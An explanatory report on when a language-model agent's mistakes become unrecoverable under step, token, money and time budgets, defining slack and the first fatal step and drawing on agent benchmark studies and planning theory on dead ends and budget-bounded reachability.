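# Recoverability within a budget for language-model agents

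## How can a budget make an agent's mistake final?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it finishes or reaches a limit. A run's budget is the steps, tokens, context window, money or time it may use. An agent can reverse many of its mistakes, for example by restoring a deleted line or moving a file out of the wrong folder. But reversing a mistake also uses budget, so a mistake becomes final once every possible repair would need more budget than the run has left.

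Suppose a coding agent has 20 steps to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The code has two files with similar names, and at step 5 the agent starts editing the wrong one. It runs the tests at step 14, sees them fail, and realizes its mistake. Recovering would take seven steps: one to restore the old file, two to find and read the correct one, two to edit it, one to run the tests and one to submit. Only six are left. The edit did no lasting damage, and the agent could still have fixed the bug if the limit had been 21 steps or if it had run the tests one step earlier.

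Real runs fail in a similar way. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed at step 2 without an error message, so the agent wrote every page in the wrong directory. The first sign of the problem came at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the agent was not in a repository.

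A run can still succeed after an error like this. In the same dataset, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Some of the mathematics of agent reliability leaves out recovery. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states two of its results under an "absorbing-failure" convention, in which a failed step stays failed and a run succeeds only if every step does. (Under that convention, if steps were independent, an agent that is right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time.) The same paper notes that agents that retry a call or change their plan break the convention. Their chance of success can be higher than the product of their per-step success rates, as long as the budget has room for the retries.

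### The loop, the harness and the policy

The harness is the software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final message, which may be hundreds of calls later. Codex resends the history with every query, so the model's only input is the text that the harness includes.

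*Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studies web agents. A single web page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so the harness shows the model only the latest page and the model's own earlier responses. Each response contains reasoning, a plan, a note to itself and one browser command, and only the command affects the browser. If the agent saw a price three pages back, it can no longer see that price unless it wrote it down in one of its responses.

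A run's trajectory is its full record, from the task to the last action and result. The policy is the rule that picks the next action, which here usually means a model together with its harness. The policy involves chance because the model samples its output. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. On the other 45, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same budget.

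The harness belongs in the definition because it changes what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed 34% of tasks under one harness and 45% under another. A much smaller change can also matter. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a count of the commands used so far to each tool result, because without it agents tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing.

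### Five budgets

- A step budget caps the number of actions or model calls in a run, such as the 100 steps that Shen and colleagues allowed for each bug.
- A token budget caps the text that the model processes over the whole run, and some harnesses count only what it writes.
- The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can use in one call, input and output together, so a long history can fill it while the token budget is still ample.
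- A money budget caps what the run may cost, in fees for the model or, for an agent that buys things, in purchases.
- A time budget caps the minutes on the clock, including those that pass while a slow command runs.

An agent cannot get back the steps, tokens, money or minutes it has used. The context window is different, because a harness can free space in it during the run. Codex does this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary once it passes a threshold.

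Several limits usually apply at once. In one of the two harnesses in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, the agent had 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds for each turn, and whichever ran out first stopped it. Such limits are usually set for practical reasons. *Setting Limits*, a page in the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing models, warns that a model can get stuck on a task "with no realistic prospect of completing it". Limits can also shape what a test measures. The designers of AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, set its step limits at about twice the average human completion time to penalise brute-force exploration, according to *MAPLE* (2026), which presents an agent for such tasks.

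A run is truncated when a limit ends it, and evaluations differ slightly in how they score truncated runs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts every run that exceeds its cap as a failure. Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced by then, though AISI notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect". So a coding agent that has written a correct fix and only has to announce it may pass under one set of rules and fail under another.

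### States, actions and goals

The standard description of such problems in planning theory is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) after each action, and a reward that marks the goal. For the coding agent, the state is everything about the machine that could matter later, including file contents, installed packages and running programs. An action is a command. The goal is any state in which the bug is gone, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

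Outside the agent itself, a past mistake can therefore harm the chances of reaching the goal only through the state it left behind and the budget it used. In the date example, the agent can repair the state in one step by restoring the file, but it cannot recover the ten steps it used from 5 to 14. If two agents face identical repositories, one with fifteen steps left and the other with three, perhaps only the first can still finish, so a full description of the situation must include the remaining budget. Ishmam and Marino formalize this for web tasks in which the same action always has the same effect. In these tasks, whether success is still attainable depends on the state of the browser and the remaining budget. The agent's beliefs affect its next action, but they cannot make success possible when the state and budget rule it out.

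Agents rarely see the whole state. A web agent sees a rendering of the page but not the session data or the state of the site behind it. The model for this is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent gets an observation that depends on the state and has to act on its history of observations. An agent that has made a mistake may therefore not know it. In the website run above, the failed command and a successful one would both have produced no output. The repair may also use more of the budget than it would for someone who knew the state. *PACE* (2026) describes ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, where an agent learns what a drawer holds only by going there and, if necessary, opening it. A person who knew where the apple was could fetch it in two commands, while an agent that does not know may open eight drawers first.

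### Three reasons why a run fails after a mistake

A **dead end** is a state from which no policy can reach the goal, however large the budget. Sokoban, a puzzle that Lin and colleagues use to test agents, has many dead ends. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner away from its target stays there. Harnesses also create dead ends. In the web tasks of Ishmam and Marino, sending a message to the user ends the episode, so a wrong answer sent at step 3 is final even though nearly the whole budget is left.

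An **effective dead end** is a state from which the goal is reachable in principle but not within the remaining budget. The date-parsing agent is in one at step 14. Suppose an ALFWorld task is to put a cooled apple on the countertop, and the agent has put it there warm. The agent needs five commands to take the apple, go to the fridge, cool the apple, go back and put it down, so it can't finish with fewer than five steps left. *PACE* points out that the game responds to a command it does not accept with "Nothing happens." and still counts it as a step, so one mistyped command with five steps left makes the task impossible to finish.

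The remaining reason is a **policy failure**, in which a repair exists and fits the budget but the agent does not find it. Shen and colleagues took a failed run on a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib and restarted the agent 32 times from each of two neighbouring points. After step 5, when the agent had just read one class of the code, 9 of the 32 restarts succeeded. At step 6 the agent ran a file search because it thought the cause lay in a different class, and none of the 32 restarts from there succeeded, though that result is compatible with a success rate of a few per cent. The search changed no files and left 94 of the 100 steps, so the commands that fixed the bug from step 5 would still have fixed it from step 6, unless all nine successes had needed every remaining step. The restarts from step 6 failed because the agent kept its wrong idea about the cause.

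The way a run ended is often a misleading guide to why it failed. *SkillDAG* (2026) sorts the 46 failures of an agent that played 140 episodes of ALFWorld with a cap of 30 steps. Thirty-eight of the failures hit the cap, but only eight were cases of sensible exploration that ran out of steps. In 32 of the 46, the agent was repeating commands that had no effect, often trying to use an object in another room without going there. The remaining six stopped early in a wrong final state.

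The reason a run fails can change as the run goes on. An agent that repeats useless commands starts with a policy failure, since a repair is available and fits within the remaining budget. Each repetition uses a step, and eventually even the shortest way to the goal no longer fits. From then on the agent is in an effective dead end, and even a perfect policy could not reach the goal. The answer to why the run failed therefore depends on which moment is examined. Right after the mistake, the useful questions are whether any repair existed and, if so, whether it fit within the budget.

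### Why the remedy depends on the reason

Extra steps can't get an agent out of a dead end, so the only remedy is to avoid entering one. A harness can require confirmation before an irreversible command, or keep a backup, which turns a dead end into an ordinary state that takes steps to leave.

The remedy for an effective dead end is a larger budget or using less of the current one, for example by running the tests sooner. *MAPLE* tripled the step limit on AndroidWorld, which raised its agent's success rate by 5.1 percentage points, to 81%. The paper attributes the gain to deliberate self-correction over several steps, because random guessing would have made the average run far longer. This is only indirect evidence of how the agent achieved the extra successes. Even with the higher limit, 19% of the tasks remained unsolved.

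When the policy is at fault, more budget soon stops helping. *ReflexGrad* (2025) presents a method for recovering from errors within a run. In its tests on ALFWorld, going from 5 to 10 steps added 20.1 points of success, and going from 10 to 20 added 14.2, of which the last five steps contributed only 2.2. Success levelled off near 90%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining failures to knowledge the model lacked. Such an agent has to get better at the task or at recovering. *PivotOPD* (2026) trains specifically for recovery. After a pivotal mistake, a teacher model with the same information as the student picks the single best next action for the student to learn. Ishmam and Marino have a stronger model rewrite a small web agent's failed runs from the first wrong step onward, then train the small agent on the result. One of the largest gains they report is 9.4 points from getting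 out of loops.

An agent that chooses the wrong remedy can waste many steps on it. Zhao and colleagues studied what agents did after the point from which no recovery followed. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mostly kept repairing the wrong problem, and those runs accounted for 39% of all the wasted steps. A higher limit would probably have led to more such repairs. It might also have rescued a few of the runs, because "unrecoverable" in that study means only that the annotators saw no recovery, and the record of a failed run is not enough to tell whether a repair was impossible, beyond the remaining budget or merely overlooked.

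## How is recoverability within a remaining budget defined?

Suppose that every action uses a fixed amount of the budget and has a deterministic result. Let the cost-to-go, c∗(s), be the smallest budget that suffices to reach the goal from state s. The state is recoverable with remaining budget b when c∗(s) ≤ b. In a dead end, c∗(s) is infinite. The slack, b − c∗(s), is the amount the agent can still waste, and the run is unrecoverable once the slack is negative.

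*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), which studies how search programs allocate computing time, adds the time already used to the minimum time still needed to finish (the cost to go). The sum is the least computing time that a complete run through the current state can take. A run is recoverable exactly when this sum does not exceed the original budget.

### How slack changes during a run

Let an action of cost k lead from state s to state s′. The remaining budget falls by k. The cost to go can fall by at most k. If it fell by more, the agent could take this action, follow the cheapest path from s′, and reach the goal from s for less than c∗(s), which is by definition the least possible. The action therefore reduces slack by

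k + c∗(s′) − c∗(s),

which is zero if the action lies on a cheapest path and positive otherwise. Slack never rises. If each step costs 1, a step that changes nothing loses one unit of slack, and a mistake that takes r steps to repair loses r + 1, because the mistake itself also used a step.

Suppose a task needs 12 correct steps and the agent has a limit of 20 steps. The agent takes eight correct steps, but step 9 is a mistake that takes five steps to repair. It then wastes three steps, for example by reading the same file three times.

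| After | Steps left of 20 | Cost to go | Slack, limit 20 | Slack, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 20 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| step 8, all correct so far | 12 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| step 9, the mistake | 11 | 9 | 2 | −3 |
| step 10, wasted | 10 | 9 | 1 | −4 |
| step 11, wasted | 9 | 9 | 0 | −5 |
| step 12, wasted | 8 | 9 | −1 | −6 |

With a limit of 20, the agent can still recover after the mistake and two wasted steps, but a third wasted step is fatal. With a limit of 15, the mistake is fatal. The mistake uses six units of slack in both cases, so it is fatal whenever the agent has less than six units of slack beforehand, which here means any limit below 18.

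Engineers who schedule jobs on processors with hard deadlines have long used a similar quantity called laxity. *Laxity dynamics and LLF schedulability analysis on multiprocessor platforms* (Lee, Easwaran and Shin) defines it as the time left until a job's deadline minus the processing time the job still needs. In each unit of time, laxity stays the same if the job runs and falls by one if it waits. A job with negative laxity will miss its deadline. A job with zero laxity will miss its deadline unless it runs without a break until it finishes (Davis and Kato, *FPSL, FPCL and FPZL Schedulability Analysis*). An agent with zero slack is in the same position, since every remaining step must be optimal.

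Agents differ from scheduled jobs in two ways. A waiting job doesn't lose finished work, so its laxity falls by at most one per unit of time, while an agent can lose six units of slack in one step. Scheduling algorithms also take each job's longest running time as given, but an agent rarely knows its cost to go. *Search as Computation Allocation* points out that this cost is uncertain to the searcher until it has explored the relevant part of the problem, even when every action is deterministic. Bounds can sometimes settle whether a run is recoverable. A complete plan that fits the remaining budget proves that it is, and a proof that every route needs more than the remaining budget shows that it is not. When neither is available, the run still has a definite slack, but its value is unknown.

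### The first fatal step

Ishmam and Marino prove that a failed run of a web agent has exactly one first fatal step. For a step budget T, they define ν(t) as 1 if the agent can still succeed within T − t further actions from the browser state after the first t actions, and as 0 otherwise. When every action uses one step, ν(t) = 1 means that the slack is zero or more.

The theorem has four assumptions:

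- The step budget is finite.
- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The reward is 0 or 1, and the agent receives it once, at the end.
- The task is solvable from its initial state within the budget.

Under these assumptions, every failed run has a unique step t∗ such that ν is 1 before it and 0 from then on. At t∗, the agent could have taken an action that kept the task solvable, but it took a different one.

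In the proof, ν is 1 at the start of the run by assumption. It is 0 at the end, because the run has failed and either no steps remain or the agent has closed the episode by sending its answer. To show that ν never goes from 0 back to 1, suppose ν(t+1) = 1, so that some sequence of at most T − t − 1 further actions leads to success from the state after step t+1. Adding the action the agent took at step t+1 to the front of that sequence gives a sequence of at most T − t actions. Because results are certain, the added action leads to the same state again, so the longer sequence succeeds from the state after step t, and ν(t) = 1. Therefore, if ν(t) is 0, ν(t+1) is 0 too, and ν changes exactly once during the run. Just before the change, a successful sequence still existed, and its first action would have kept the task solvable, so the agent must have taken a different action.

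Each assumption matters. With an unlimited budget, for example, an agent can click back and forth between two pages forever. Success remains possible after every click, so no click is fatal, even though the agent never succeeds.

If a task is unsolvable from the start, such as one that needs 12 steps but has a limit of 11, the formula gives step 1 as the first fatal step, even though no other first action would have helped. A benchmark's designers can exclude such cases by showing one successful run within the limit for each task.

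If the reward has more than two values, a run may have several fatal steps. Suppose a coding task is scored by how many of its ten tests pass. The best score still attainable never rises during the run, but it might drop from ten to nine at step 12 and from nine to four at step 30. The first fatal step therefore depends on which score counts as success. It is step 12 if all ten tests must pass, and step 30 if nine are enough.

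Real environments violate the assumption that an action's result is certain more often than any other assumption. On a live shopping site, an item that was out of stock may be available again after the agent refreshes the page. Ishmam and Marino say that on such sites ν(t) becomes the best achievable probability of success, which can go up as well as down, and that defining the first fatal step then requires a threshold. With a threshold of zero, part of the theorem still holds. If even the best policy has no chance of success from some state, no possible later result can restore one, because otherwise the chance would already have been positive. But the theorem's last claim fails, because the agent may take the best available action at every step and still lose its last chance through bad luck.

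### When a repair may or may not work

If the result of every action were certain, the agent could plan the best sequence of actions in advance. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) makes this point about a traveller with a deadline. If all travel times are certain, the traveller can do as well by fixing the route before the trip as by choosing it on the way, but if they are random, the traveller may do better by reacting to delays. An agent whose commands sometimes fail should also react to what happens, so the definition has to use a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions, and a probability instead of a yes or no.

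Let P(s, b) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches the goal from state s with remaining budget b. It satisfies

P(s, b) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · P(s′, b − k(a)),

where k(a) is the cost of action a, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. At the goal P is 1 for any remaining budget of zero or more. It is 0 if the budget is negative, or if the agent is not at the goal and can't afford any action. The equation works backwards from small budgets. Once the values for all smaller budgets are known, each action's chance of success is an average of known numbers, and the best action is the one with the highest average.

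Suppose one repair is available, each attempt takes four steps and works with probability 0.3, and a successful attempt completes the task. For budgets of four steps or more, the equation becomes P(b) = 0.3 + 0.7 · P(b − 4). With 3 steps left, the agent can't make an attempt, so its chance is 0. With 7 steps it can make one attempt, so its chance is 0.30. With 11 steps it can make two, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and with 20 steps it can make five, which gives 0.83. Without a limit the chance is 1, since the agent can keep trying until an attempt works.

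Comparing the remaining budget with the average number of steps a repair takes (4 / 0.3, or about 13) is an unreliable test of whether a run can recover. That rule would count a run with 11 steps left as lost, though it has a 51% chance of success, and a run with 15 steps left as safe, though it fails about a third of the time. The chance of success can also rise during a run. With 11 steps left, the same repair attempt raises it from 51% to 100% if it works and lowers it to 30% if it fails.

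Road traffic researchers use this recursion for the stochastic on-time arrival problem, in which a traveller wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget τ. In *Pruning Techniques for the Stochastic on-time Arrival Problem* (2014), a traveller who spends a time ω on the first road has τ − ω left for the rest of the trip. Travel times vary continuously, so *Dynamic programming systems for modeling and control of the traffic* (2019) replaces the sum with an integral over the possible times on each road. This version also suits an agent's time and token budgets. The agent's next command will use one step, but it might take ten seconds or ten minutes.

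The best action can depend on how much budget remains. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) gives a small example with two actions. One is a gamble that reaches the goal with probability 0.25. The process can repeat the other until it works, but each failure uses one unit of budget. With no budget to spare, the process should gamble. With one unit, it should try the repeatable action once and gamble only if that fails, a strategy that succeeds with probability 0.4. With no limit, it should never gamble, because repetition is certain to succeed. Similarly, a coding agent with forty steps left may do best to trace a bug to its cause, but with two steps left it may do best to submit its best guess.

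Hahn and Hartmanns describe the standard way to compute P for a step limit. The method starts by giving every goal state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round, it replaces each non-goal state's value with the highest average value that one action can lead to. After n rounds, the values are the best chances of success within n steps. The earlier rounds give the chances for all smaller limits, so one computation shows how the chance grows with the budget.

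The computation is manageable for 100 steps, but it can be much harder when costs are large numbers, because the recursion needs a value for every combination of state and remaining budget. A budget of two million tokens has far more possible values than one of 100 steps. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies how hard it is to decide whether the probability of keeping a total cost within given bounds exceeds a threshold. The problem is PP-complete even for a random process that makes no choices and never returns to an earlier state. The class PP contains NP, so a fast general method probably does not exist. For a language-model agent, the computation is also difficult because nobody has a list of the states or knows the probabilities.

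### Whether a repair exists and whether the agent will find it

Both ν and P describe what the best possible behaviour could achieve. Shen and colleagues instead define the prefix value V as the probability that a particular agent succeeds if it resumes from a given point in its run with the remaining budget. V depends on the model, the harness and the agent's history, including any wrong ideas in it.

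The two approaches can give opposite results. In one of Ishmam and Marino's web tasks, the agent has to buy several products and send the user the confirmation codes, one of which is B644DDC66C. Suppose the agent buys that item but leaves the page without writing down the code, the shop never shows the code again, and the harness has removed the old page from the agent's history. Sending a message with the right ten characters would still complete the task in one action, so ν is 1, and the slack is positive as long as more than one step remains. But if each character is equally likely to be any of the 16 hexadecimal digits, the agent's chance of guessing the code is about one in a trillion, and it can't try again because sending a message ends the episode.

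This example shows a weakness in asking only whether some action sequence succeeds, since the sequence may depend on facts the agent has no way to learn. The date-parsing agent from the start of the report is a milder case. It has to find and check the fix, and it is one step short, so its run is lost. But ν is still 1, because someone who already knew the correct edit could finish in four steps, without finding and reading the right file or running the tests.

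A definition between the two uses the chance of success under the best policy that relies only on what the agent can observe. For the lost code, this chance is also one in a trillion. For a given state and remaining budget, V is at most this chance, which is at most P. A repair must therefore exist at any point from which the agent sometimes succeeds, but one may still exist where the agent never does.

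V can also rise during a run when an agent notices its error, even in a deterministic environment. Shen and colleagues therefore define the point of no return as the earliest step from which V stays below a threshold for the rest of the run. They require an upper confidence bound on V to be below 0.15, because a sample can't show that V is exactly zero. With their method, the upper bound is still about 0.10 after 24 failures in 24 restarts. A better model could have a later point of no return on the same trajectory, or none before the end.

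V has the advantage of allowing degrees of responsibility. Shen and colleagues divide each drop in V by the agent's success rate at the start, and in a failed run these shares add up to 100%. Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time. In one failed run, V falls from 0.60 to 0.45 at step 3 and to 0.15 at step 7, rises to 0.30 at step 8, and falls to 0 at step 12. The shares are 25% for step 3, 50% for step 7, −25% for step 8 (negative because the agent partly recovered) and 50% for step 12.

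Which definition to use depends on the decision. Ishmam and Marino correct failed runs for use in training. If a correction starts after the first fatal step, the training example still contains a mistake from which no continuation can succeed. Starting too early only makes the teacher rewrite more steps than necessary. The definition should therefore depend on whether success was possible at all, rather than on the small agent's own chance of finding the repair, which the training is supposed to improve.

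Deciding whether to stop an agent and start it again requires V, which Shen and colleagues compare with the chance that a fresh run would succeed within the remaining budget. They recommend a restart when the fresh run's chance is sufficiently higher. A restart is a kind of repair, so it also has to fit the budget. If the harness could reset everything in one step, the 12-step task's cost to go would never exceed 13 steps, and the task would have no dead ends as long as the agent could still call the reset. With 11 steps left, however, a reset would not leave enough steps to finish the task.

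Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, measure recoverability as regret, which is the agent's expected loss minus that of the best possible recovery policy under the same tool failures. The loss counts unresolved failures and tokens used, with less weight on later steps. Regret is useful for comparing how well agents recover on average, but it can't show whether a particular run can still be recovered. When recovery is impossible, the best policy fails too, so an agent that fails using equally few tokens has no regret. Their efficiency score also falls only gradually as resource use rises. A successful run with the highest resource use observed still scores two thirds as much as one that used no resources, while under a hard limit a single extra step can turn success into failure.

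### Several budgets at once

When a run has limits on steps, tokens, money and time, a state is recoverable if a single repair fits within all of them. Checking each limit separately is not enough. Suppose an agent has 8 steps and 10 minutes left to find which of its edits broke a program. Running the full test suite would take 3 steps and 15 minutes, and checking the files one at a time would take 12 steps and 4 minutes. The first repair fits the step limit and the second fits the time limit, but neither fits both, so the state is unrecoverable unless some other repair does.

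A single number for slack is therefore no longer enough. The cost to go becomes a list of combinations, here (3 steps, 15 minutes) and (12 steps, 4 minutes), and the run is recoverable if at least one of them fits within the remaining budgets. The theorem about the first fatal step still holds if each action always uses a fixed amount of each budget. The proof adds the agent's last action to the front of a successful sequence, and that action fits within each budget because the agent has already used the amount it requires.

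For the context window, the condition is that every model call in the repair fits the window, which can't be checked by adding up the tokens used so far. A repair may include a compaction. Compaction can make room for the repair, but if the summary omits something the agent needs, it can also make the repair harder to find.

### Objections to the definition

One objection is that the definition can single out a minor step when an agent dithers. In the 12-step example, the first fatal step is the agent's third read of the same file, which is no worse than the two before it and much less harmful than the mistake at step 9. Ishmam and Marino accept that the first fatal step need not be the root cause a person would name, such as misreading a page three steps earlier. They defend the definition by pointing out that even a run with no single wrong click has one step after which the shortest way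 to finish no longer fits in the remaining budget.

The reply is right that the first fatal step marks a deadline, so help that arrives after step 12 comes too late, whatever caused the trouble. The losses of slack are a better guide to the cause. In the example, slack fell by nine units, from 8 to −1. The mistake at step 9 accounts for six of those units and the three wasted steps for one each, so an account of why the run failed should start with the mistake.

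Even so, a loss of slack is not always a fault. An agent that looks for an apple in an empty drawer loses slack, but opening the drawer may have been the best choice given what it knew. Measuring the loss against the best policy with the same observations avoids this problem, though that policy is usually unknown. For their annotation study, Ishmam and Marino also considered the start of a loop that the agent never leaves as the point of failure. This is often closer to what went wrong, but it depends on what the agent did later, since the same step would not have counted if the agent had left the loop in time.

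Another objection is that the definition describes the harness rather than the error. The agent can recover from the same mistake with a limit of 20 but not with a limit of 15, and someone may have chosen the limit only to save money. The harness also affects how many steps a repair takes. If it had a command that undid the mistake in one step instead of five, the mistake would use two units of slack, and the agent could recover even with a limit of 15.

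Whether an error is unrecoverable depends on the budget and the available actions. The loss of slack partly separates the error from the budget, because it is the same six units under both limits. If a report on a failed run gives this loss and the slack the agent had before it, readers can work out which limits would have made the mistake fatal. A definition without a budget would never count a run in the repair example as lost, because without a limit the chance of success is 1 no matter how many attempts fail.

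Shen and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of the error from that of the shrinking budget. They restarted ten failed runs from various points with the full 100 steps and compared the results with restarts that had only the steps left in the original run. In six of the ten, the step with the largest drop in V stayed within three steps of where it had been. Where it moved, it moved later, so some of the drop measured late in those runs came from the lack of remaining steps. For a smaller model that often ran out of steps, it moved later in all ten. The objection therefore carries more weight for agents that usually finish close to their limit. For these agents, measuring V only with the remaining budget can make a shortage of steps look like a bad decision.

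## What does planning theory say about goals on a limited budget?

The standard planning problem for an agent whose actions have costs and uncertain results is the *stochastic shortest path problem*, a type of Markov decision process (MDP). The agent has to find the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest average total cost, with no limit on the total. The theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) drops this assumption. It defines a dead end as a state from which every policy has zero probability of reaching the goal.

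This definition leaves out the budget, so it does not cover effective dead ends. A planner can account for the budget by assigning a penalty to failure or by setting a hard limit on resource use, and the two methods can lead to different actions.

### Why dead ends break shortest-path planning

Planners often solve the shortest path problem by value iteration. They start with a guess of each state's cost to go, called its value, and improve the guesses in rounds. In each round, for each state, they add the cost of each available action to the average old value of the states that action may lead to. The lowest total becomes the state's new value. The goal's value is always zero.

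Suppose a dead end has a single action, which costs 1 and leads back to the same state. If the first guess is 0, the value is 1 after one round and 100 after a hundred. It grows without limit because the agent never reaches the goal, so the dead end has infinite cost. If the best action in another state has a 1% chance of leading to the dead end, the average cost there is infinite too.

When every policy has some chance of hitting a dead end, all policies have infinite average cost, so a planner can't use average cost to rank a policy that fails 1% of the time above one that fails 99% of the time. If the agent can avoid the dead ends, a policy with a finite average cost exists, but value iteration still never finishes because it keeps updating every state, including the dead ends. Kolobov and colleagues show that search methods that start from a known initial state can handle this easier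 case, because the estimated costs of the dead ends grow until the search drops the actions that lead to them.

### A price on failure

An obvious fix is to charge a penalty D when the agent enters a dead end and to end the run there. Kolobov and colleagues show that this can make a state with some hope look worse than a dead end. Their example is a state with one action, which costs ε(D + 1). It leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The average cost is

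ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the action costs 1.01 and the agent incurs the penalty in 99% of cases, so the expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01. The dead end costs 100. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the state's expected cost is always ε more than the penalty.

Their solution is to let the agent give up anywhere. Wherever the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more, the agent pays D and stops. The value of a state other than the goal becomes

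J(s) = min{ D, min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ] },

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to s′. In the example, trying costs 100.01 and giving up costs 100, so the agent gives up. The state now costs the same as a dead end, and no state can cost more. The planner doesn't have to know in advance which states are dead ends, either. The value of a dead end climbs from round to round as before, but it stops at D.

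Giving up works like an extra action, available in every state, that costs D and leads straight to the goal. For example, a coding agent might be able to hand the task to an engineer who charges D. Some policy then reaches the goal with certainty from every state, so the problem is again an ordinary shortest path problem that the usual methods solve.

The dead-end penalty D determines how much risk the agent takes. In another example from the same paper, the agent can choose a risky action with a cost of 1, which reaches the goal half the time and a dead end otherwise. It can also choose a safe action with a cost of 3, which always reaches the goal. At D = 4, the risky action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the planner ranks the two actions equally even though the risky one fails half the time. The safe action is better when D is above 4, and the risky one is better when D is between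 2 and 4. When D is 2 or below, the agent gives up without trying either.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that every such problem has a threshold for D, the penalty for failure, above which the best policies first maximise the probability of success and then, among policies equally likely to succeed, minimise the average cost of the successful runs. They propose this ordering for cases like an ascent of Mount Everest, where failure may mean death and no finite penalty seems right. They knew of no principled way to find the threshold, but on 21 benchmark problems a hand-picked D of 500 gave policies that were optimal under both criteria. Finding them this way was at least ten times faster than solving the two-stage problem directly.

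Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects to both criteria. It is unclear what failure rate a given penalty for failure will produce, and a policy that maximises the probability of success may be too conservative, for example by accepting a much higher cost for a tiny gain in safety. Otsubo instead minimises cost among the policies whose failure probability stays below a chosen level. The best policy may then have to choose between actions at random. If the agent above is allowed to fail in 10% of runs, it should take the risky action in 20% of runs and the safe one in the rest, which lowers the average cost from 3 to 2.6.

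### How a price differs from a hard limit

A penalty for failure is a poor substitute for a budget because it doesn't limit how many steps the agent uses. The repair from the previous section uses four steps per attempt and works 30% of the time, so it takes about 13 steps on average. If the penalty for failure is equivalent to 20 steps, the agent should keep trying until the repair works, since each failed attempt leaves it in the same state, with an average of 13 steps still to go. It will use more than 20 steps in 17% of runs and more than 40 in 3%. Under a hard limit of 20 steps, it has to stop after five attempts.

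The price model can also make an agent give up too early. If the penalty for failure equals 12 steps, the agent should give up immediately under this model, because success would take 13 steps on average. But under a hard limit of 12 steps, it could make three attempts and have a 66% chance of succeeding. Under the price model, the decision depends only on the average number of steps still to come, not on the number already used. Similarly, *The Odds of Staying on Budget* points out that walking may be safer than taking the bus for a traveller with a deadline, even when the bus is faster on average.

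Under both approaches, an agent should stop once success is impossible. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a criterion that first maximises the probability of success and then minimises the average cost of all runs, including failed ones. The cost of a failed run counts only until the goal is out of reach, when the agent can take a giving-up action that ends the run. An agent with a step limit should therefore stop at the first fatal step, since any later steps are wasted. This is difficult in practice because the agent would have to know that it had passed that step.

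### Reaching a goal within a number of steps or a total cost

*Step-bounded reachability* is the highest probability of reaching the goal in at most n actions, whatever they cost. *Cost-bounded reachability* is the highest probability of reaching it at a total cost of at most B. For an agent, a step limit makes the problem step-bounded, and a limit on tokens or money makes it cost-bounded.

Value iteration solves the step-bounded problem by working up from zero steps, as the previous section described. The traditional method for costs is to *unfold* the model by making a separate copy of each state for every amount the agent may have spent. A repository with 40 cents spent and the same repository with 90 cents spent become two states. In the unfolded model, an effective dead end meets Kolobov and colleagues' definition of a dead end, because no policy can reach the goal from that combination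 of state and spending. The planner can then ignore the cost limit and compute the ordinary probability of reaching the goal.

The problem with unfolding is that it creates so many copies. Hahn and Hartmanns tested it on a protocol in which four processes reach agreement by tossing coins. The original model has about 41,000 states, but with a limit of 2,653 tosses, the unfolded version has 53.9 million states and took 365 seconds to build.

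They avoid this by keeping one copy of the model and raising the budget one unit at a time. The method first computes each state's best chance of success with a budget of zero, when the agent can take only free actions. It then allows one unit. An action that uses this unit leads to a value already computed in the zero-budget round, while a free action leads to a value from the current round, which may still change. If only calls to an outside service use the budget, an agent can run many free local commands in a row, so the method repeats its updates until the values settle before it allows the next unit. For the coin protocol, this took 37 seconds and 62 megabytes of memory.

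As with step limits, computing the result for one budget also gives the results for all smaller budgets, which shows where more budget stops helping. For a larger, six-process version of the protocol, the highest chance of finishing had practically levelled off at 4,016 tosses.

### Why the best action depends on the budget left

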